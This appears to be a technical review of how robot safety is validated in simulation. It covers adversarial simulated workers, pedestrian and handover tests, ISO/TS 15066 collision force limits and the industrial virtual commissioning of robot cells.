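In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) put a simulated worker in a robot cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone walks through its beams. They planted one flaw at a time: a scanner zone that was too narrow, a robot elbow that stuck into a maintenance bay, and a missing piece of fence. The worker had 30 possible movements, each combining a step or turn with a way of standing or leaning. Each attempt consisted of eight movements over 1.6 seconds, and exposed the hazard if the worker could touch the robot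 while it was moving.

An optimizer called Monte Carlo tree search chose the movements. It keeps a tree of the sequences tried so far and returns more often to branches that earned high rewards, while still trying new ones. If the worker is d meters from the robot and the robot's fastest joint moves at v meters per second, the reward after a movement is

e^v / (d² + 1)

so it rises as the worker gets closer or the robot moves faster. Two versions of this search found the planted hazard in 57 of 60 runs of up to 200 attempts each. Random movements found it in 14 of 30.

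In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), the same team tried the method on six simulated workplaces typical of industry. People who hadn't helped develop the method designed the workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. A contact now counted only if its estimated force could exceed the limit for that part of the body. The team ran each search ten times per workplace, with up to 320 attempts per run.

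| Planted flaw | Tree search: average attempts (runs that missed it) | Random search: average attempts (runs that missed it) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 16 (0) | 37 (0) |
| Sensor mat too narrow | 132 (1) | 203 (4) |
| Speed limit safe for arms but not for the head | 83 (0) | 116 (1) |
| Robot within reach of the light curtain before it can stop | 15 (0) | 29 (0) |
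| Scanner stops only the nearer of two robots | 69 (0) | 174 (2) |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 (0) | 71 (0) |

The flaw in the sensor mat was the hardest to find. The robot's cell has fences on three sides and an open front. A mat on the floor in front of the opening stops the robot when someone steps on it, but the mat doesn't extend past the sides of the cell. A worker can stand beside the fence, off the mat, and reach around the end of the fence into the cell. The robot keeps moving and can hit the worker's arm. In the one run that missed this hazard, the tree search had converged on a similar collision with a force below the limit. A wider mat or a longer fence would remove the hazard.

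Random search still found the flaw in 53 of 60 runs, so most of these hazards weren't hard to find. The tree search mainly saved time, since random search needed about 1.4 to 2.9 times as many attempts. A real cell may have several flaws or none, and Huck and colleagues note that their search can't yet handle more than one at a time. The attempts were also too short to reveal hazards that take longer to develop, such as a colleague restarting the robot while someone is still inside the cell.

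Some of the hazards the software finds may not be real. It calculates whether the worker's arms could reach the robot rather than moving them, and it counts a contact even if the robot is moving away from the person. Someone therefore has to replay each collision and judge whether it could happen in practice.

### Mistakes in a normal workflow

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) starts from a worker's normal workflow and looks for dangerous deviations. In its example, a worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for a driverless cart to pass, walks back to the robot, puts the part down and waits again. With four possible actions in each of the six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Only 266 of them are feasible, because a worker can't, for example, put down a part before picking it up.

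The search first runs these sequences at normal settings, starting with those that contain the fewest mistakes. A mistake means adding, omitting or replacing a step, or swapping two neighboring steps. It then takes the riskiest sequences and varies the walking speed and where the worker puts the part, to see whether the risk increases further. The risk score at each moment is

- 0 if the robot moves slower than a set speed, typically 250 mm/s
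- e^(−d) if it moves faster but is still d meters from the worker
- 1 + F/F_max if it moves faster and touches the worker, where F is the estimated force and F_max the limit for that part of the body.

A sequence counted as hazardous if its score exceeded 1.7, meaning contact at more than 70% of the force limit. With 500 simulations, the search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300, it found 16.9 and random search found 17.2, so the risk score brought no gain. This is probably because the search reserved 60% of its simulations for the first stage, so with 300 it could try only 180 of the 266 sequences before choosing which to refine.

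The smaller search found hazards closer to normal behavior, with an average of 2.6 mistakes per sequence compared with 3.0 in the larger search. But the simulated worker always took the same path between stations, so neither search could find a hazard that depends on someone taking a shortcut.

### From possible to likely

An adversarial worker can show that a hazard is possible, but not how likely it is. Huck and colleagues adapted their 2020 method from one that also rewards probable actions, but removed that reward because they wanted to find hazards regardless of probability. This makes sense when the remedy is a wider mat, but a developer who has to estimate how often someone will get hurt also needs to know how often people behave in the way that leads to the hazard.

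If a worker has a 1% chance of getting each of six steps wrong, independently of the others, three mistakes happen in about one cycle in 50,000. If the chance is 0.1%, they happen in about one cycle in 50 million. A tenfold error in the assumed rate of mistakes therefore changes the estimated frequency a thousandfold. The assumption of independence may matter even more, because a tired or rushed worker may make several mistakes in a row.

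These numbers can only come from extensive observation. If nobody walks around the mat in 3,000 observed cycles, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% per cycle. At 500 cycles a day, someone could still walk around it once every two days on average. Observations from the first week may also underestimate the risk, since people get used to the robot.

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, limit how strange the adversary's behavior can be. Their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to maximize

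−(robot's score) − λ × (difference from normal motion)

With λ = 0, the simulated person can move in any way that makes the robot fail. As λ increases, the motion has to more closely resemble that of a reference person, as measured by a neural network trained to tell the two apart. Repeating the training with many values of λ shows how badly the robot can fail at each level of naturalness.

The team tested RIGID on a simulated arm that scratches an itch for a seated person. The robot policies succeeded nearly every time with the person they had trained with, but RIGID found many failures with fairly natural motion. Eight novices then used the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. At the same level of naturalness, the failures RIGID found were worse than any of theirs, but nine people are too few to show that it finds every important failure.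 The reference person was also simulated, so "natural" here means similar to another model. Even with real reference data, the score would measure how closely a motion resembles the reference, not how often people move that way.

### Pedestrians and interruptions

Simulated pedestrians can be too cooperative. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) surveys test environments and shows that most use hand-written rules to move pedestrians. The social force model pulls each pedestrian toward a goal and pushes them away from obstacles and other people. Another common method, ORCA, has each agent share responsibility for avoiding collisions.

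Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach head-on and must move a combined 0.8 m sideways to pass. If the simulated pedestrian moves 0.4 m, a robot that also moves 0.4 m passes the test. A real person looking at a phone may not move at all, in which case the same robot would hit them. Replaying the recorded paths of real pedestrians avoids this error, but the recorded pedestrians don't react to the robot even when it blocks their way.

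Simulated crowds are also often too uniform. *TAGA* (2025) criticizes benchmarks in which every pedestrian walks alone at the same preferred speed, since up to 70% of people in typical public spaces belong to a group. Its own simulator takes walking speeds and group shapes from published measurements of real crowds. Xia and colleagues use neural networks to generate pedestrians' paths and full-body movement, so a robot's camera can see which way a person is turning. Neither study shows that these more realistic pedestrians react to a robot as real people do.

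Pedestrians who stop unexpectedly are a useful test. According to *Beyond Isolation* (2026), human operators waited correctly in about 82% of these pauses, while navigation policies typically gave up on their target or kept driving into the person's space.

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests robot arms with simulated people in three roles: instructors who point or demonstrate, collaborators who hand over or carry objects, and intruders who disrupt the task. The best of three policies succeeded in 53% of instructor tasks and 50% of collaborator tasks. All three succeeded in only 10% of intruder tasks, often because they continued with their original plan after the interruption. The intruders followed fixed schedules, which made the comparison between policies fair but meant the intruders never flinched or backed away. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as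 a real-world safety evaluation.

For a walking humanoid, these tests would also have to simulate people who stand close to the robot or try to catch it as it falls. A wheeled robot or a fixed arm usually stays upright when it stops, but a humanoid can fall on someone.

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation with real people instead. Thirty volunteers took part in 320 runs with a small wheeled robot, which was limited to 0.6 m/s and ran eight versions of conventional navigation software. The team had also planned to test learned policies, but left them out because most of those trained with social costs performed too poorly in the real world. The simulated pedestrians may be partly responsible, but the study didn't investigate the cause. It also didn't repeat its runs in simulation, but the team has published the tracked paths of the robot and the volunteers,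 so other researchers could check whether simulated pedestrians keep the same distances.

### Handing an object to a person

Robot-to-human handover is one of the few tasks for which researchers have compared a simulated person with real ones. The robot, a humanoid torso called BERT2, picks up an object on command and holds it out. When the person signals that they are ready, it checks whether they are looking at the object, have a hand on it and are pulling. It should let go only if all three are true.

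In *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues tested a robot's control code with a method from chip design. Software generates tests, checks each result against a list of requirements, and records which requirements and lines of code the tests have reached. Engineers then write or generate more tests to cover anything missed. The simulated person was a floating head and hand, and the simulated sensors were perfect.

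In a second study, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), the team compared three ways of generating the person's actions. One strings actions together at random. Another does the same but ensures that the person activates the robot. The third uses a model of the whole handover. A program finds a path through the model that leads to a chosen event, such as the robot letting go, and the person's actions along that path become the test.

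| Tests | All three checks satisfied | Gripper closed too near the hand | Robot hit the person above 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 random, robot always activated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 from the model | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Random actions rarely produce a handover. In another batch of 100 random tests, the person never activated the robot in 55, and the tests covered only 7 of the 20 possible combinations of human and robot behavior. Tests from the model covered the other 13. But only the random tests caught the gripper closing near the person's hand, so both kinds of test are worth using. The robot also exceeded 250 mm/s in every test, so any of the methods would have revealed that flaw.

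This approach suits hand-written code, which has distinct steps that an engineer can model. A learned policy may have no such steps, but the engineer could still model the person's side of the task.

### Comparing the simulated person with real people

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster et al., 2016) reports a later experiment in which ten volunteers each attempted the handover ten times after some practice.

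| | First simulation | Volunteers | Simulation after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Success rate | 80% | 88% | 87.8% |

The first simulation's success rate was fairly close to the real one, but the failures were different. In simulation, the robot kept dropping the object. With the volunteers, it dropped the object only twice, and the other ten failures were sensing errors. In seven of those, the volunteer pulled too gently for the robot to detect. The simulated person had always pulled with at least 5 newtons, and the team lowered this minimum to 1 newton by trial and error until the failure rates matched. Because the simulation was tuned to these results, its close agreement with them is not an independent test, which would require new volunteers.

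The tuned model was still wrong about how close people come to the robot's hand. One requirement was that the hand move slower than 250 mm/s whenever it is within 10 cm of the person. The volunteers came that close in at least 90 handovers, and the robot met the requirement each time. The simulated person never came within 10 cm in 500 handovers, so the simulation couldn't test the requirement, even though its success rate was almost exactly right.

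The volunteers also weren't typical workers. Eight of the ten had experience with robots, and all had instructions to complete the task correctly. None of them tried to take the object before they were ready, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people make mistakes or misuse the robot.

Other comparisons with real people cover behavior that has little to do with physical safety. *PACT* (2026), for example, simulates household members using a method whose developers compared simulated people's hourly intentions with those of real people over several days. This may show whether simulated people cook at plausible times, but not whether they put their hands where real people would.

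None of the three studies by Huck and colleagues compares the virtual worker with real workers or accident records. Researchers could start with reports of past accidents, recreate each workplace in simulation as it was beforehand, and check whether the search finds the behavior that led to the injury without being given details of the accident. Accident reports include only mistakes that led to accidents, so estimating how often workers make such mistakes would still require observing ordinary shifts.

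## Simulated and measured collisions against injury limits

When a simulated robot hits a simulated worker, the tester must decide whether the contact would hurt a real one. For industrial robots, testers compare the contact's force and pressure with the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. The limits apply to power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch people if the contact is gentle enough.

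### Limits for each part of the body

The specification limits both force and pressure, because a force that is harmless when spread over a flat surface can hurt at a corner. It also distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, for example a hand against a table. In transient contact, the robot bumps into a body part that can move away, and the contact lasts less than half a second. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the limits are twice as high for transient contact, except on the skull, forehead and face, where they are the same. A robot may therefore press a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons and hit a free one with up to 280. The same limits apply to the chest, while the limit for the face is 65 newtons for both kinds of contact.

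ISO carried these limits over into ISO 10218-2:2025, its safety standard for installing industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that one annex lists limits for 29 body regions and another describes how to measure contacts. The main text now requires companies that install such robots to measure the forces and pressures. Zanella and colleagues point out that under the new standard only a complete application can count as collaborative, not a robot arm by itself. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver.

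The limits come from research on pain rather than injury. The pressure limits for trapped body parts come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call the force limits preliminary because they come from unverified data in earlier literature.

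### From a force limit to a speed limit

To plan a robot's movements, engineers need to know how fast it may go. The specification therefore treats the robot and the body part as two masses, with the body's tissue as a spring of stiffness k between them. A spring that pushes back with force F stores the energy

E = F²/2k

When the robot arrives at speed v, only part of its kinetic energy goes into the spring, because the impact also sets the body part moving. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the energy stored at that moment is

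E = ½μv², with 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F/√(μk)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for each body region. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, they give these speeds:

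| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.4 m/s |
| Free chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.6 m/s |
| Free face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |
| Trapped hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | treated as infinite | 0.16 m/s |

The robot has to move more slowly when it could hit the chest than when it could hit a free hand because the chest, though softer, is too heavy for the robot to push aside. A trapped hand can't move aside either, so the permitted speed is less than an eighth of that for a free hand.

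The last row follows Zanella and colleagues, who argue that a trapped body part should be treated as immovable. The specification lowers the force limit for trapped parts but doesn't change their mass in the formula. With the hand's usual 0.6 kg, the formula would permit a speed of 0.68 m/s. If the hand is immovable, the same model predicts a force of about 590 newtons at that speed, more than four times the limit.

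### The robot's effective mass

The effective mass of an arm is the mass that someone hit by it would feel. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the mass of the load. This ignores the arm's pose and the direction of the impact, although both matter. An arm with a bent elbow can fold when it hits something, so it feels light. An arm that's stretched out straight and hits something end-on feels much heavier, because its joints can't yield.

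A more exact formula uses the inertia matrix M and the Jacobian J from the simulator's equation of motion:

1/m_robot = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

where u is the direction of the impact. For an arm made by Franka Emika, the specification's estimate is 5.5 kg, while the exact formula gave 2.9 kg in one set of tests.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi write in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) that the simple estimate is often far too high, which makes robots needlessly slow. Zanella and colleagues agree that it's usually too high, but add that in some poses it's too low, so the calculated speed may be unsafe.

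Benzi and colleagues also object that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues' derivation seems to resolve this objection, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any bounce. The formula is therefore the same whether or not the two separate afterwards.

### Calculated and measured forces

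Even with an agreed formula, engineers can reach very different results. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show that ISO/TS 15066 defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. In one place the definition depends only on whether the body part can move away, and in another also on how long the contact lasts. Many robot arms now detect a collision and spring back at once. If such an arm briefly pins a hand to a table, the hand can't move away, but the contact is short, so engineers can classify it either way.

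The team worked out the permitted speeds for four commercial arms under several readings of the rules, then had the arms hit a fixed measuring device. These are the results for a hand with a limit of 280 newtons:

| Assumption in the formula | Permitted speed | Measured force |
|---|---|---|
| Hand can move, mass 0.6 kg | 1.25 to 1.29 m/s | Not tested, expected to exceed 500 N |
| Hand immovable | 0.28 to 0.40 m/s | 228 to 427 N |
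| Hand immovable, exact robot mass (Franka arm only) | 0.55 m/s | 347 and 413 N |

Using the more exact robot mass made the result less safe because it permitted a higher speed, at which the force exceeded the limit by up to 133 newtons. The specification's overestimate of the mass had apparently hidden other errors. Kirschner and colleagues think a good model would also need to include how quickly the robot senses contact and how far it travels while braking.

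They conclude that the formula mostly overestimates the force on a person's back, since the measured forces were generally well below the limit of 420 newtons. This is doubtful because, if the back is assumed to be free to move, the formula gives only about 250 to 260 newtons for three of the arms at their listed test speeds. Five of the six forces measured on those arms were higher.

Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, found a clear error in the other direction. They covered a UR10e arm with a skin whose eleven pads detect contact through changes in their internal pressure. The end of the arm, moving at 0.5 m/s, hit a measuring device on a 5.6 kg sliding mass, which could move away as a person's arm would. The formula predicted 276 to 293 newtons with the specification's robot mass and 82 to 242 with the exact mass,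 but the device measured 74 to 125. The skin probably cushioned the impact, an effect the formula doesn't include.

The team also ran the same set of collisions in simulation and on the real arm, which hit a measuring device held by a person. The robot was supposed to stop or back away when a contact exceeded a threshold, and the team compared four ways of setting the thresholds. The robot reacted in 86.8% of 720 simulated collisions but only 70.1% of 216 real ones. With one setting, it reacted to every simulated contact on its upper arm but to only 57% of the real ones. Rustler and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in sensitivity between the real pads, because they had set the thresholds from measurements on other parts of the robot. The simulated skin didn't have this problem because it registered how close an object came.

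A missing reaction isn't necessarily dangerous, because the higher thresholds are meant to ignore light contact. But a developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how often the robot responds to touch. The simulation did rank the four settings correctly by average task time. In the paired trials of *MANIGUARD*, simulation also ranked performance correctly but got the rate of a safety-related event wrong.

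Because calculated forces are so unreliable, Kirschner and colleagues recommend collision-force maps. To make one, engineers adjust a measuring device to imitate different body parts, have the robot hit it at various speeds and positions, and record the force. A robot cell designer can then look up the speed at which the arm would reach 280 newtons against a hand near a given point, and start testing at that speed.

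Collision force can vary greatly with position. At 0.28 m/s, a Techman arm hit the device with 427 newtons at one point and 292 at another, 20 cm farther from its base. Without a map, finding and checking a safe speed took about 0.87 hours for one point and one body part. Three points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and a change to the cell can require starting again.

### What the measuring devices and substitutes leave out

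A measuring device stands in for the body part. It contains a force sensor and a spring about as stiff as that part, with some damping. A pressure-sensitive film can show where the force is concentrated. The device represents a trapped body part when fixed in place and one that can move away when mounted on a sliding mass. Rustler and colleagues couldn't use their slider for downward impacts because gravity would have pulled the mass to the ground.

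ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to measure and analyze these contacts and what characteristics the measuring devices must have. It covers professional use in industry and services but excludes friction, shearing and related hazards such as falls. It also doesn't explain how to find the places where contact could be dangerous, so an engineer can follow the method exactly and still miss the worst collision by testing the wrong point.

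The devices also don't show whether an edge would cut the skin. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore used pig feet as substitutes for human hands. One pendulum carried the foot, and another, with the effective mass of a light robot arm, hit it with a wedge, a pointed corner or the edge of a metal sheet. Both pendulums could swing freely. Nearly half of the 714 valid impacts cut the skin or caused deeper damage.

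At speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts, but the pointed corner cut the skin in 17% of impacts when the pendulum with the foot was at its heavier setting. At up to 1 m/s, the corner cut the skin in 25% to 32% of impacts. By comparison, the force formula lets a 10 kg robot hit a free hand at 1.4 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't permit sharp shapes on the robot, but the robot may still pick up a sharp object. The experiment couldn't measure pain because the tissue was dead, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a mark on the skin would have become a bruise.

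Finite-element body models divide a virtual body part into many small pieces, give each the stiffness of bone, muscle or skin, and calculate how the pieces deform. They can show strain inside the body, which surface sensors cannot measure. Few such results exist for robots hitting people who are free to move. Kirschner and colleagues found only three earlier injury studies of these collisions. One simulated strain in the bones of the hand and fingers, which may help predict fractures but not cuts. The other two mainly used crash-test dummies to study severe injuries to the head, neck or chest.

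Reliable models of minor injuries would need better data. According to Zanella and colleagues, existing estimates come mainly from dead bodies, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are poor evidence of when mild injuries begin in living people.

Data on the head and neck are especially limited. Pig feet can't represent them, and a force sensor doesn't record how quickly the head accelerates, which matters for concussion. Behrens and colleagues measured pain at three points on the head, but their doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact there might damage nerves.

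This pain research tested working-age adults and no children, and ISO 10218-2:2025 doesn't cover places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A developer of a home robot therefore can't assume that the limits would protect a child.

### Are the limits too strict or too lax?

Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the preliminary limits with measured ones. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body, using a hand-cranked press for trapped body parts and a pendulum for impacts. They increased the force until the volunteer felt slight pain. For blunt contact, their proposed limits are often much lower than the current ones:

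| Body part | Current limit, trapped / free | Proposed limit, trapped / free |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 / 130 N | 110 / 150 N |
| Breastbone | 140 / 280 N | 80 / 110 N |
| Abdomen | 110 / 220 N | 60 / 90 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 / 280 N | 150 / 250 N |
| Thigh | 220 / 440 N | 140 / 200 N |

For the hand, the current limits are about right by this measure. For the chest, a free impact would have to stay below 110 newtons instead of 280, which would reduce the permitted speed of the 10 kg robot from 0.6 to 0.25 m/s. The data also don't support doubling the limit for every free impact, because the ratio between the new limits for free and trapped body parts averaged 1.8 but ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

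Behrens and colleagues set their proposed limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as in the Mainz pressure limits, so about three quarters of people would already feel slight pain at the limit. The calculation also assumes that 70% of the workers are men, who have higher thresholds at many points on the body. In their model, an impact on the breastbone has to be about 1.7 times as strong to hurt a man as to hurt a woman.

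Other studies aren't enough to determine how much to adjust for this, because several tested only men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 men, and *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90.

But slight pain isn't an injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that causes pain, and they ask whether pain limits are worth the lost productivity. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the force, limits based on bruising could let robots move about three times as fast. Zanella and colleagues see pain as a cautious substitute while good data on mild injuries are lacking. This seems reasonable for blunt contact if the limits reflect pain thresholds, but the measurements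 suggest that the limits for the chest and abdomen don't.

Some researchers think the limits are based on the wrong quantity. Kirschner and colleagues argue that pain doesn't show how severe an injury could be, which a risk assessment needs to establish. They would prefer limits on quantities that a robot can control directly, such as its speed and mass. Others use the energy of the impact, which is easier to limit while the robot is moving. But as Zanella and colleagues note, a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. They also point out that collision limits barely address long contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together.

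### Choosing the worst case for a learned policy

An arm that repeats a programmed path reaches each point in the same pose and at the same speed every time, so an engineer can look for places where it might trap a hand and measure the force there. A learned policy may reach for the same part from the left in one trial and from above in the next, retry a missed grasp, or hold an object with a corner pointing outward. These variations can change the speed, effective mass, contact area and body part at risk, so nobody knows beforehand which collision would be the worst.

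Simulation can narrow the choice of which collisions to measure. The tester can record the speed, pose and direction of movement at every step of thousands of simulated trials, calculate the possible force on each body part within reach, and measure the worst cases on the real robot. But the formula may rank the cases wrongly. For the Techman arm, it gave the same force at the two points where the measurements differed by 135 newtons. The tester should therefore also measure some cases that the formula ranks lower.

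A collision-force map could be more useful because it describes the robot rather than the policy, and retraining doesn't change how heavy the arm is or how quickly it brakes. If a separate safety controller detects contact and stops the arm whatever the policy commands, one map could serve every version of the policy, as long as the tool and load stay within the tested range. If the policy controls the reaction, a new version might keep pushing where the old one backed away. A detailed map covering 50 points and 12 body regions would take about 520 hours to make, at 0.87 hours per measurement.

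The simplest alternative is to assume the worst-case collision. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a Franka arm that can't tell which body part it might hit would have to stay below about 0.15 m/s to protect a face that can move away, and 0.10 m/s if the face could be trapped. A robot that can tell it could only hit, say, a person's arm or abdomen, without trapping it, could move more than ten times as fast.

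Benzi and colleagues instead propose a control layer that limits the robot's energy. It scales down any command that would exceed a set energy budget, so it could in principle work with a learned policy, though they have tested it only in simulation. With either kind of limit, the developer must also consider what the robot might pick up. The 0.10 m/s figure is for an empty arm, and a 3 kg load would lower it to about 0.08 m/s.

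## Industrial reports on virtual commissioning of robot cells

Factories tested robots in simulation long before robots ran learned policies, mainly to find mistakes in the programs that coordinate a robot with the machines around it. A robot cell is a work area, usually fenced, where one or more robots work with conveyors, fixtures and sensors. An industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) determines when each machine moves. Engineers commission a new cell by starting it up and correcting it until it works. In virtual commissioning, they first run the real PLC program against a simulated cell, often before the physical one is built.

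### How the program runs against a simulated cell

A PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs in a short, repeating cycle. In a real cell, the inputs come from sensors and the outputs go to valves, motors and robots. In virtual commissioning, the simulator receives the outputs, moves the modeled machines and sends back the readings their sensors would give. *Development and Validation of Digital Twin Behavioural Model for Virtual Commissioning* (2025) describes this for a Festo training line. At the line's first station, a pneumatic cylinder pushes workpieces out of a magazine, and the model exchanges five signals with the PLC.

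The PLC can be real or emulated on an ordinary computer. Ganesan and Dharmaraj (2019), in *Software in Loop Virtual Commissioning at Volvo Cars Torslanda*, used an emulator for a spot-welding station with five robots because an emulator is cheaper and quicker to set up. A real PLC gives results closer to those in the plant.

A robot program typically lists target points and speeds, and the robot's controller works out the exact path between them. Malik (2025) points out in *Virtual Robot Controllers for Enhancing Reliability in Industrial Robot Commissioning* that a general-purpose simulator only approximates this calculation, so its joint positions, paths and cycle times can be wrong. A virtual robot controller is an emulator for one make of robot, often supplied by the manufacturer, that runs the same program as the real controller. Malik connected one to a simulated Universal Robots arm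 in a cell that assembles battery modules for adjustable hospital beds. The simulated arm continuously matched its joint positions to the emulator's. Each robot needs its own emulator, so a cell with four robots needs four running at once.

The connection between the PLC and the simulator also affects the simulation's results. An engineer quoted in Automation World's *Virtual Commissioning of a Robotic Cell* (2019) puts the delay at 300 to 500 milliseconds over OPC, a common industrial communication standard, and at 15 to 20 milliseconds over a direct link. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers 30 to 50 cm during the longer delay, so a slow connection can create a simulated collision or hide one.

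Companies usually call the simulated cell a digital twin, but it cannot be kept in sync with a physical cell that has not been built. Mohamademin and Nguyen (2025), in *Digital Twins on Multi-Purpose Robotic Cell with Visual Components Simulation Software*, call a simulation that exchanges no data with the physical system a digital model. They worked on a bearing maker's robot cell and lacked the time and resources for a full twin.

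### One fault, from signal to correction

Suppose a pusher slides boxes to a spot where a robot picks them up, and only one of the two machines may be there at a time. The PLC should clear the robot to enter once a sensor confirms that the pusher has retracted. The programmer has mistakenly made the clearance depend on the PLC's command to retract the pusher.

1. The PLC commands the pusher to retract and clears the robot in the same cycle.
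2. The simulated pusher takes 0.6 seconds to retract, but the arm reaches the spot after 0.4 seconds.
3. The simulator finds that the arm and the pusher overlap and reports a collision.
4. The engineer looks at the recorded signals and sees that the robot got its clearance 0.6 seconds before the sensor switched on.
5. The engineer adds the sensor to the condition and runs the simulation again. This time the arm waits.

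The engineer should also simulate a jammed pusher, whose sensor never switches on, to check that the robot stays out and the PLC raises an alarm. *Virtual Commissioning of Industrial Control Systems* (Schamp, Van De Ginste and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work which found that the most frequent fault in machine control software is a missing reaction to an undefined state. After these tests, the engineer can load the corrected program into the real PLC.

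The simulator's timing determines whether it catches this mistake. If the modeled pusher retracts in 0.3 seconds, it is out of the way before the arm arrives, and the faulty program passes. The Festo study notes that movement times in such models are typically approximations. It is therefore safer to check the signals directly and flag every moment when the robot has clearance but the sensor is off. Schamp and colleagues propose automating such checks. The engineer defines which states and transitions are allowed, and the software reports any others and saves a video. They demonstrated this on a small training system but had not yet measured its benefit.

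### What companies report finding

JR Automation, a builder of automated systems, used virtual commissioning for a parcel-sorting cell with a large Fanuc robot and more than 25 simulated sensors. According to Automation World, its engineers found mechanical interference and programming errors that they would otherwise have seen only after building the cell. They could also check the interlocks and the handshake signals that machines use to coordinate. An engineering manager said the method had saved weeks of debugging, but the company didn't yet know whether it had paid off financially.

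Liebherr's *Knowing beforehand how it will work in production* describes a palletizing cell whose robot feeds different workpieces to a gear-cutting machine. The company simulated malfunctions and collisions as well as normal operation. It says this shortened commissioning "significantly" but gives no figure and doesn't say which faults it found.

Volvo Cars' experience suggests that virtual commissioning is harder to use across a whole factory. Ganesan and Dharmaraj write that the company had tried it successfully with various software since 2014 but hadn't managed to use it on a larger scale. Their test used an existing station, so it couldn't show what the method would have saved during construction. In another project, which ended in 2017, a supplier used virtual methods to develop two new stations for Volvo's body shop. *Virtual preparation and commissioning of production systems including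 PLC logics*, a summary by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped fund the project, reports higher productivity in production preparation but gives no figure.

### How much time it saves

The largest savings figures are claims by companies that sell the software. Siemens' *Simulation shortens real commissioning time up to 70%* states its figure in the title. Siemens' *Virtual commissioning* says that PIA Automation Austria cut the downtime for optimizing a customer's system from nine weeks to three. Rockwell Automation's *Change What's Possible* says that Daifuku Webb, which makes material handling systems, cut its engineers' time on site for an airport project from several months to about three weeks. None of these claims is backed by a comparison with a similar project done without simulation.

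Academic case studies can be just as uncertain. *Simulation Based High Fidelity Digital Twins of Manufacturing Systems* (Malik, 2023) describes a valve-assembly machine whose users estimated that simulation saved 20% to 25% of the work hours for development and commissioning, but the paper's conclusion gives a 35% decrease in development time. Hours worked and time elapsed can differ, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 2025 paper on the hospital-bed cell reports that commissioning time fell but gives no measurement. The Festo study calls the measurable benefits of such projects "often anecdotal".

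Controlled comparisons are rare. Zäh, Wünsch and colleagues ran one in Munich and published it as *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* ("The Use of Virtual Commissioning", 2006). *Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme* (Wünsch, 2008) gives the details. Sixty developers wrote and commissioned the control software for the same can press, which has 10 actuators and 17 sensors. Half of them could test their software on a simulated press first.

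| | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met when real commissioning began | 37% | 84% |
| Real commissioning time | 100 | 25 |
| Total time, including software development | 100 | 85 |

Real commissioning time fell by 75%, but total time fell by only 15%. If, for example, commissioning had taken half of the total time without simulation, a 75% cut would have saved 37.5% of the total, and longer software development would have offset more than half of that saving.

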